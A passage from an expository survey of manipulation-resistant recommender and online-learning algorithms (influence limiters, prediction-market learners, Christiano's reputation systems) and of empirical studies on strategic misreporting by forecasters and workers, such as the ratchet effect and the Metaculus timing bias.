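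An attacker doesn't benefit from using one account to create errors for another to correct, because the first account loses at least as much reputation as the second gains. A rater who wants influence for its own sake does best by rating honestly.

New honest raters also start with little influence, so the system initially discards most of what they know. Suppose the system must limit total damage to 10, and an honest rater's fully trusted ratings would reduce the loss by 0.1 per item. The rater's reputation then grows by 10% per item until it reaches 1:

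| Fake accounts the system must withstand | Starting reputation | Items until full influence | Loss reduction given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 49 | at most 3.8 |
| 1 million | 0.00001 | 121 | at most 11.1 |
| 1 billion | 0.00000001 | 194 | at most 18.3 |

Protecting against a thousand times as many accounts means that the honest rater has limited influence on only about 72 more items. In general, Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost per honest rater is at most of order log(n/c).

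They also prove that every algorithm with the same protection must lose this much in the worst case, because some accounts that rate at random will look well informed by luck. Among 1,000 accounts that guess "like" or "dislike", about one will be right on all of the first ten items, and among a million, about one will be right on all of the first 20. The system has to limit the influence of these lucky guessers, so it must also limit the influence of honest raters with the same record. No useful recommender can therefore withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, and the designer has to choose n in advance.

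The limiter counts only the immediate effect of a rating. A rating that does no harm when it arrives may still change how the system interprets later ones. Resnick and Sami leave attacks that exploit this to future work. They consider such attacks a greater threat here than in prediction markets, because an attacker who knows the filtering algorithm can easily work out the later effects.

### Advice that arrives in sequence

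Kutty and Sami's *A Prediction Market Approach to Learning with Sequential Advice* develops the same idea as a simulated prediction market. Its example is a site that publishes one news article a day and collects forecasts of whether a reader will like it. Each forecaster can see the earlier forecasts, so an attacker can gain credibility by copying an honest forecaster. Standard algorithms for sleeping experts, who predict only in some rounds, cannot distinguish a copy from the original.

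In the simulated market, each forecaster has a budget that serves as its reputation. The algorithm trades on the forecaster's behalf and credits it only for improving on the previous prediction. If a forecast has already moved the prediction all the way to the forecast value, a copy earns nothing. But a forecaster with a small budget moves the prediction only part of the way, so a copy can still earn some credit for moving it further.

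A second problem is that readers ignore articles with low predictions, so an attacker could give a good article a low prediction and nobody would discover the error. The algorithm therefore picks a small fraction of the predictions at random and raises them enough that readers look at those articles.

If every budget starts at e^(−λ), an attacker with k accounts can add at most k × e^(−λ) to the expected loss. With λ = 10 and 1,000 accounts, that maximum is about 0.045. A higher λ gives more protection but makes honest newcomers wait longer for influence.

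Kutty and Sami compare the learner with one that knows which forecasters are honest and can use all their information. This benchmark is more demanding than the best single expert. With n forecasters and m articles, the regret bound is of order n√(m log m). Ignoring constant factors, 100 forecasters would have to cover about 117,000 articles before the bound fell below 1 per article.

The proof assumes that honest forecasters combine all earlier honest information perfectly and that attackers' forecasts do not mislead them. The algorithm could also make forecasters race to report public news, as market scoring rules do when traders hold the same information.

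Kutty and Sami (2011), in *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets*, allow attackers to plan ahead, such as by providing good data now to build a reputation they can use in a later attack. They prove a regret bound for this case, but the bound requires unusually good feedback. A learner predicting coin tosses, for example, would have to find out each coin's true bias afterwards, not just how the coin landed.

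### When users report the losses

The influence limiter relies on the target user to report truthfully whether a prediction was right. In many online markets, the learner has to get this feedback from people who may be lying. *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) gives the example of a marketplace that recommends merchants based on reviews, where a merchant pays for good reviews.

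Suppose honest users have an average loss of 0.2 with merchant A and 0.6 with merchant B. B has bribed 40% of users to report a loss of 1 with A and 0 with B. The average reported loss is then 0.52 for A and 0.36 for B. A standard no-regret algorithm will choose B, which triples the honest users' loss.

In Christiano's model, each decision is made for one user, who then reports the losses. The goal is for any group H of honest users to do nearly as well as if its members had known one another from the start, pooled their data and followed the best expert. (An expert here is a rule for choosing merchants.) With M users outside the group, K experts and T decisions, the group's regret is of order

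√(T(M + ln K)).

For 1,000 users who each make 100 decisions with the help of ten experts, the bounds without constant factors are:

| Malicious users | Total regret of honest users | Regret per honest decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 3,200 | 0.036 |
| 900 | 9,500 | 0.95 |

If 90% of users are malicious, the guarantee is almost worthless after 100 decisions per user, but after 10,000 the regret per honest decision falls to about 0.095.

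The guarantee applies to every group at once, because the algorithm doesn't need to identify the honest users. In the example, the honest users will mostly get A, and the bribed users can keep B. The guarantee also holds for groups of honest users with different tastes.

The algorithm builds on sleeping experts. A good expert should ideally sleep whenever the learner serves a malicious user, so that false reports can't damage its record. Christiano gives each expert a small learning algorithm that decides how awake the expert should be for each user. It starts by keeping the expert awake for every user, then learns to keep it asleep for users whose reports lower its weight. The expert that recommends A will therefore learn to sleep when the learner serves a bribed user. In the long run, no expert can do much better than the learner while awake, which limits the regret of every honest group.

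A social network can strengthen the guarantee, because malicious users can befriend one another freely but find it harder to befriend honest people. If every user has d friends, Christiano replaces M in the bound with a number of order

N × (α + (ln d)/d),

where N is the number of users and α is the fraction of friendships between honest and malicious users. With 1,000 users, 200 friends each and α = 1%, this is about 36, compared with M = 100 if 10% of users are malicious.

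The protection is much weaker if the learner sees only the loss of the merchant it recommended. With 1,000 users and 50 merchants, Christiano's lower bound implies that no algorithm can guarantee low regret within the first 25,000 decisions. By then, each user could have independently tried half the merchants.

### Deciding whom to deal with

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) applies the same type of guarantee to users who decide whether to deal with one another. In the motivating game, Alice can pay 1 to do Bob a favour worth slightly more than 1 on average. The favour often fails by chance, so if Bob reports no benefit, others can't tell whether he was unlucky, Alice did nothing, or Bob is lying.

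The protocol keeps a probability of interaction for every pair of users, starting at 1. It then repeatedly looks for small changes that would help some group by having its members interact more with one another and less with outsiders. Once no such change would help much, every group does nearly as well as if it had excluded everyone else. There are too many possible groups to check one by one (100 users can form about 10³⁰), so the algorithm uses semidefinite programming, an optimisation method that works with pairs of users instead.

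If each user has k interactions and gains or loses at most 1 in each, the honest users lose at most on the order of k^(2/3) to each malicious user, or about 100 when k = 1,000. Under any protocol, they can lose on the order of √k, or about 32, because they need that much experience to identify a malicious user. In the published version, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (2016), Christiano notes that the method works even when most users are malicious and nobody deals with the same partner twice.

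| | Influence limiter | Christiano's reputation system |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | one target user | every honest group at once |
| Whose feedback the learner needs | the target user's | any honest users' |
| Same source must advise repeatedly | yes | no |
| Maximum damage per malicious account | c/n in total | order k^(2/3) over k interactions per user |

The influence limiter limits damage more tightly, but it needs many ratings from the same people for the same target. Christiano accepts a weaker limit to cover large communities, where a user may rarely hear from the same source twice.

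### Can a limit on damage replace truthfulness?

An attacker can have a reason to attack even if it can do little damage, contrary to Resnick and Sami's argument, because its profit may not depend on its net damage. The seller in the first example improved the shop's predictions overall and still promoted seven poor products. Under the influence limiter, a rater who reached full influence after 49 items and rated another 100 honestly would have a reputation of about 11. The rater could then give 11 completely wrong ratings at full influence.

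The limiter treats an error about a phone case the same as an error about a dangerous charger. If the learner were given advance information about which predictions mattered most, it could weight losses on them more heavily. For example, if an error about the charger counted ten times as much, a rater would need ten times the reputation to have full influence over the charger prediction. But this requires some information about the stakes, which a limit on damage was meant to make unnecessary.

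Christiano's guarantees assume that some users are honest, but the protocol gives them no incentive to be. In the favour game, the protocol uses an internal currency to share gains equally, so a user can profit by slightly understating a benefit. If users understate too much, others stop dealing with them and worthwhile favours no longer happen. Christiano shows that no protocol can avoid this in general, because the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a buyer and a seller with private valuations cannot always be induced to make every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

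The limits also leave an incentive to create fake accounts, since each new one can do a little more damage. Christiano suggests that newcomers pay a deposit large enough to cover the harm they could do, and get it back if the interaction goes well. This would discourage fake accounts without requiring information about anyone's motives, but honest newcomers would also need enough money for the deposit.

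## Do real forecasters, buyers and workers behave this way?

Workers often hide their ability when they clearly benefit from doing so, and forecasters in one large tournament shifted their reports in the direction that theory predicts. There is much less evidence on how experts behave when they know that an algorithm is updating the weight it gives them. Researchers can rarely observe what a person privately believes or could achieve, so the most informative studies compare similar people, or the same people, under different incentives.

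### The Weather Channel's wet bias

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 forecasts for 42 US locations with rainfall records from nearby weather stations. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. The average same-day forecast was 8.6 percentage points too high in the warmer half of the year and 2.9 points too high in the colder half.

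A popular explanation is that viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine, so commercial forecasters prefer to err towards rain. They would be responding to their audience, not to a learner's weights. A learner that used squared loss would reduce the weight of such a forecaster. If it rains on 5.5% of days, a forecaster who always reports 20% has an average loss of 0.073, compared with 0.052 for one who always reports 5.5%.

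Bickel and Kim did not test this explanation and suggest a different cause. The channel's meteorologists edited the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probability itself, which software adjusted to match. The software counted any probability up to 29% as dry and seems to have treated all of these as nearly equivalent. Forecasts for eight days ahead, which the meteorologists rarely edited, were also 5.2 points too high on average. Bickel, Floehr and Kim likewise attribute the channel's results to its forecasting policies and tools in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*. The wet bias is therefore weak evidence that forecasters respond to incentives of any kind.

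### Forecasters who may prefer early rewards

Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, awards reputation points soon after an outcome is known, using a strictly proper logarithmic score. If the question is whether a leader will resign this year, forecasters could receive their points in March if the leader resigns then, but they must wait until the year ends if the leader stays. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that impatient forecasters have a reason to overstate the chance of a resignation, because they care more about the score they would receive early.

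If a forecaster cares w times as much about its score when the event happens as when it doesn't, its best report has odds w times the odds it believes. With a belief of 0.3 and w = 1.1, the best report is 0.32.

Hoga and Lehmann compared 775 Metaculus questions that had a fixed date, such as election results, with 798 questions about events that could happen early. They studied 202 forecasters who each made at least 80 predictions of both kinds. When these forecasters gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time if it had a fixed date and 17.1% if it could happen early.

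The two sets of questions covered different topics and may have attracted different people. Hoga and Lehmann therefore weighted the predictions to balance the topics, and compared each forecaster's predictions on one kind of question with the same forecaster's predictions on the other. The difference remained:

| How often the events happened | Average report, fixed date | Average report, could happen early |
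|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |

The difference is better established than its cause. Forecasters may honestly believe that wars, resignations and inventions will come sooner than they do. Hoga and Lehmann reply that the bias reverses when a question asks whether something will *not* happen, and they consider it implausible that a cognitive bias would do this. But a mistaken belief would produce the same reversal, because someone who overestimates the chance that a government will fall also underestimates the chance that it will survive.

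Impatience would also have to be very strong to explain the whole effect. Moving a report from 32.9% to 36.4% takes a w of about 1.17, and moving one from 70.4% to 79.1% takes a w of about 1.6. Half the predictions looked no more than 118 days ahead, and over 118 days a discount rate of 10% a year would raise a report of 32.9% only to about 33.6%, even if the event happened immediately. Hoga and Lehmann suspect that fully self-interested forecasters would distort their reports far more than these did, but that would require a discount rate much higher than 10% a year.

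The simplest remedy is to award all the points on a fixed date, which Hoga and Lehmann consider the best option in most areas. An adaptive learner could similarly wait until the deadline to update its weights. This would remove the incentive to favour early events, but it would not correct mistaken beliefs or stop colleagues or the public from admiring a forecaster as soon as a bold prediction comes true.

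### Contests and professional forecasters

Contests that reward only the top scores give forecasters a much stronger reason to misreport. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 college basketball contest. He modelled the other contestants' likely entries as well as the games, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". This is direct evidence of strategic reporting, but it comes from one person, and winners may be more likely than other contestants to have done this.

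Professional economists can gain from publicity as well as accuracy. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum studied twenty years of US growth forecasts from the Blue Chip survey. Many forecasters regularly departed from the consensus, although it was more accurate than nearly all of them. How far they departed varied with the type of employer, which is consistent with a model in which forecasters who benefit most from publicity depart furthest. The pattern could also arise because different employers hire people with different economic models, or with more confidence in their own views.

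Reputation can also push forecasts closer together. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen compare two theories in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006). In one, forecasters compete in a contest with one winner and exaggerate their differences. In the other, they want to seem well informed to an audience that takes their reports at face value, so they shade those reports towards what everyone already expected. Forecasts alone are hard to interpret, since economists may also agree because they use the same data, or disagree because they know different things.

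Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems. Hoga and Lehmann cite a series of experiments by Olivier Armantier and Nicolas Treich in which participants changed their stated probabilities to hedge or reduce risk. These results show that people will misreport probabilities for gain, but the participants were managing their own financial risk, not competing for influence.

### Workers who hide their ability

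The evidence is strongest for the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because a good performance would bring harder targets or lower pay. Stanley Mathewson recorded a typical case in 1931. Piece-rate workers in a tyre factory raised their earnings to $12 a day, and the company cut the rate. After that, they were careful not to earn more than $7 a day, which they had learned was the most the company would pay.

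The effect was harder to produce in early laboratory experiments. In a 1998 study by Ananish Chaudhuri, most participants revealed their ability even when it could be used against them, and those setting the targets often failed to exploit it. In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems* (Cooper, Kagel and colleagues, 1999), Chinese students and managers played a game between planners and firms. Participants learned to hide high productivity only gradually, and never did so completely. Raising the stakes fivefold led to more strategic play at the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and managers helped the managers play strategically but made little difference to the students.

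Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, used a simpler game with 159 participants in France. Some played firms that rented out a food stand, and others played able workers who ran it. A computer played the less able workers. The game had two stages:

1. The firm charged a low fee, and the worker chose high or low output. An able worker earned 35 units from high output and 22.5 from low output.
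2. The firm saw the output but not the worker's ability, and chose a fee for the second stage, which counted double. An able worker who then chose high output earned 70 units if the fee was low and 34 if it was high.

An able worker who revealed their ability and then faced the high fee earned 69 units in total. One who hid it and then got the low fee earned 92.5. In two other versions of the experiment, either the worker could choose between two firms or the firm could choose between two workers:

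| | No competition | Two firms per worker | Two workers per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able workers' first-stage choices that hid their ability | 61% | 0% | 12% |
| Firms' high-fee offers after high output | 92% | 30% | 94% |
| Firms' high-fee offers after low output | 12% | 5% | 46% |

When two firms competed for each worker, able workers could safely reveal their ability, because at least one firm offered the low fee 97% of the time. When two workers competed for each job, firms exploited high output as often as before, but hiding ability no longer guaranteed good terms. After low output, firms often still charged the high fee, and they approached the other worker first 37% of the time.

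Able workers probably did not hide their ability out of confusion. In a one-stage version without competition, they chose low output only 4% of the time, and they rarely chose it in the second stage of the main game, when they no longer had a reason to hide it. The main weakness is the small sample. The 280 first-stage choices in the version without competition came from 14 able workers, nine of whom usually hid their ability and four of whom never did.

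Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, used real work. Students in Texas stuffed envelopes for two ten-minute periods at 20 cents each. One group had a fixed rate. In another group, anyone who completed more than 29 in the first period received only 10 cents each in the second. Two further versions judged workers in teams of seven, and cut everyone's rate if at least four members exceeded 29:

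| Condition | Average output, first period | Workers who completed 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 34.6 | 24% |
| Individual threshold | 29.4 | 71% |
| Team threshold | 33.5 | 29% |
| Team threshold, after three minutes' discussion | 31.7 | 53% |

Under the team threshold, each worker could work at full speed and hope that others would hold back, so output was close to normal. After a short discussion, much of the restriction of output returned, even though nobody could check whether the others kept their word. This suggests that a learning algorithm that judges sources as a group discourages withholding only if the sources cannot coordinate.

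Because the experimenters announced the threshold in advance, this study shows how people respond to a known penalty, but not whether they would anticipate one. Workers who restricted their output were also less productive later, probably because they had had less practice. The simple models leave out this disadvantage of holding back.

*Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm* (Bellemare and Shearer, 2014) reports a field experiment at a tree-planting firm. Planters started at a trial pay rate, which the firm would raise if their average productivity was below that on similar land where it had committed to a rate. This gave planters a reason to work slowly, and productivity was 20% to 40% lower without the commitment. A sense that the trial rate was unfair might also have reduced effort, but the reduction was smaller when workers had less time left to benefit from a higher rate, as the ratchet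 effect predicts.

Evidence from ordinary records is more mixed. Cardella and Depew cite one study of student results that suggests teachers reduce effort under some bonus targets, and another of farm contracts that found little sign of ratcheting.

### Traders and buyers

In *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2012), Lian Jian and Rahul Sami tested the theory of delay and bluffing. In laboratory markets with a fixed order of trades, participants delayed more when their information was complementary, as the theory predicts, but they did not bluff more. This fits the earlier examples, in which delay was safer and more profitable than bluffing. But participants may also have left the price alone because complementary information means little without the other trader's.

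The ratchet experiments provide indirect evidence about buyers who face a learning seller. A buyer who refuses a good price to keep later prices low is in much the same position as an able worker who gives up income now to avoid a higher fee later. Field evidence is hard to get because an advertising exchange records bids but not what the bidders think the space is worth, so a strategic refusal looks the same as a lack of interest.

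A seller could separate the two by promising a random group of advertisers that their bids would not affect later prices, much as the tree-planting firm committed to a rate on some of its land. If these advertisers accepted higher prices than the rest, the difference would measure how much the others were lowering their bids to influence later prices.

### How large a gain do people respond to?

People in the ratchet experiments stood to gain far more from holding back than experts usually gain by misreporting to a learning algorithm. At the fees firms actually charged in the version without competition, an able worker could expect about 88 units by hiding their ability and 72 by revealing it. In the envelope task, someone with average output would earn about $14.70 by stopping at 29 in the first period and $11.40 by working at full speed throughout. These figures ignore any practice lost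 by stopping early.

| Setting | Gain over honesty or full effort | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Able workers without competition | 23% | 61% of choices hid ability |
| Envelope stuffing, individual threshold | 29% | workers at 29 or below rose from 24% to 71% |
| Metaculus events that could happen early | 0.4% of the expected score, if w = 1.17 | reports rose from 32.9% to 36.4% |
| Three experts under multiplicative weights | 0.05% of the expert's share | unknown |
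| Forward-looking expert under the Weighted-Score Update (WSU) | less than 0.001% of the expert's share | unknown |

Four of the 14 able workers never held back, even with a gain of 23%, two options and 20 rounds of practice. Few people seem likely to discover a misreport that gains them 0.05%. People may also dislike lying. Hoga and Lehmann cite research in which participants gave up money to be honest and to appear honest.

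The Metaculus result is the main reason for caution. If impatience did cause the bias, forecasters changed their reports a lot for a very small gain, perhaps out of habit or intuition rather than calculation. Software could also find gains that people would miss, as Landgraf's approach to the basketball contest suggests.

Ordinary errors may matter more to a learner than misreports of a few percentage points. The Metaculus forecasters gave an average probability of 32.9% to fixed-date events that happened 30% of the time. This error of 2.9 percentage points is about as large as the best misreport in the three-expert example, which was 3.3 points.

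None of these studies observed experts who knew that an online algorithm was updating their weight, and neither did the comparison of algorithms on football forecasts, which reused existing reports. A direct test could randomly assign participants to different update rules and give them private signals with known probabilities, so that the researchers knew what each person ought to believe.

Such a test could detect some of the predicted misreports more easily than others. If reports vary around beliefs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, researchers would need about 145 independent reports under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the misreport in the three-expert example. They would need about 4,400 for the best misreport in the forward-looking WSU example, which differs from the expert's belief by only about 0.6 points.
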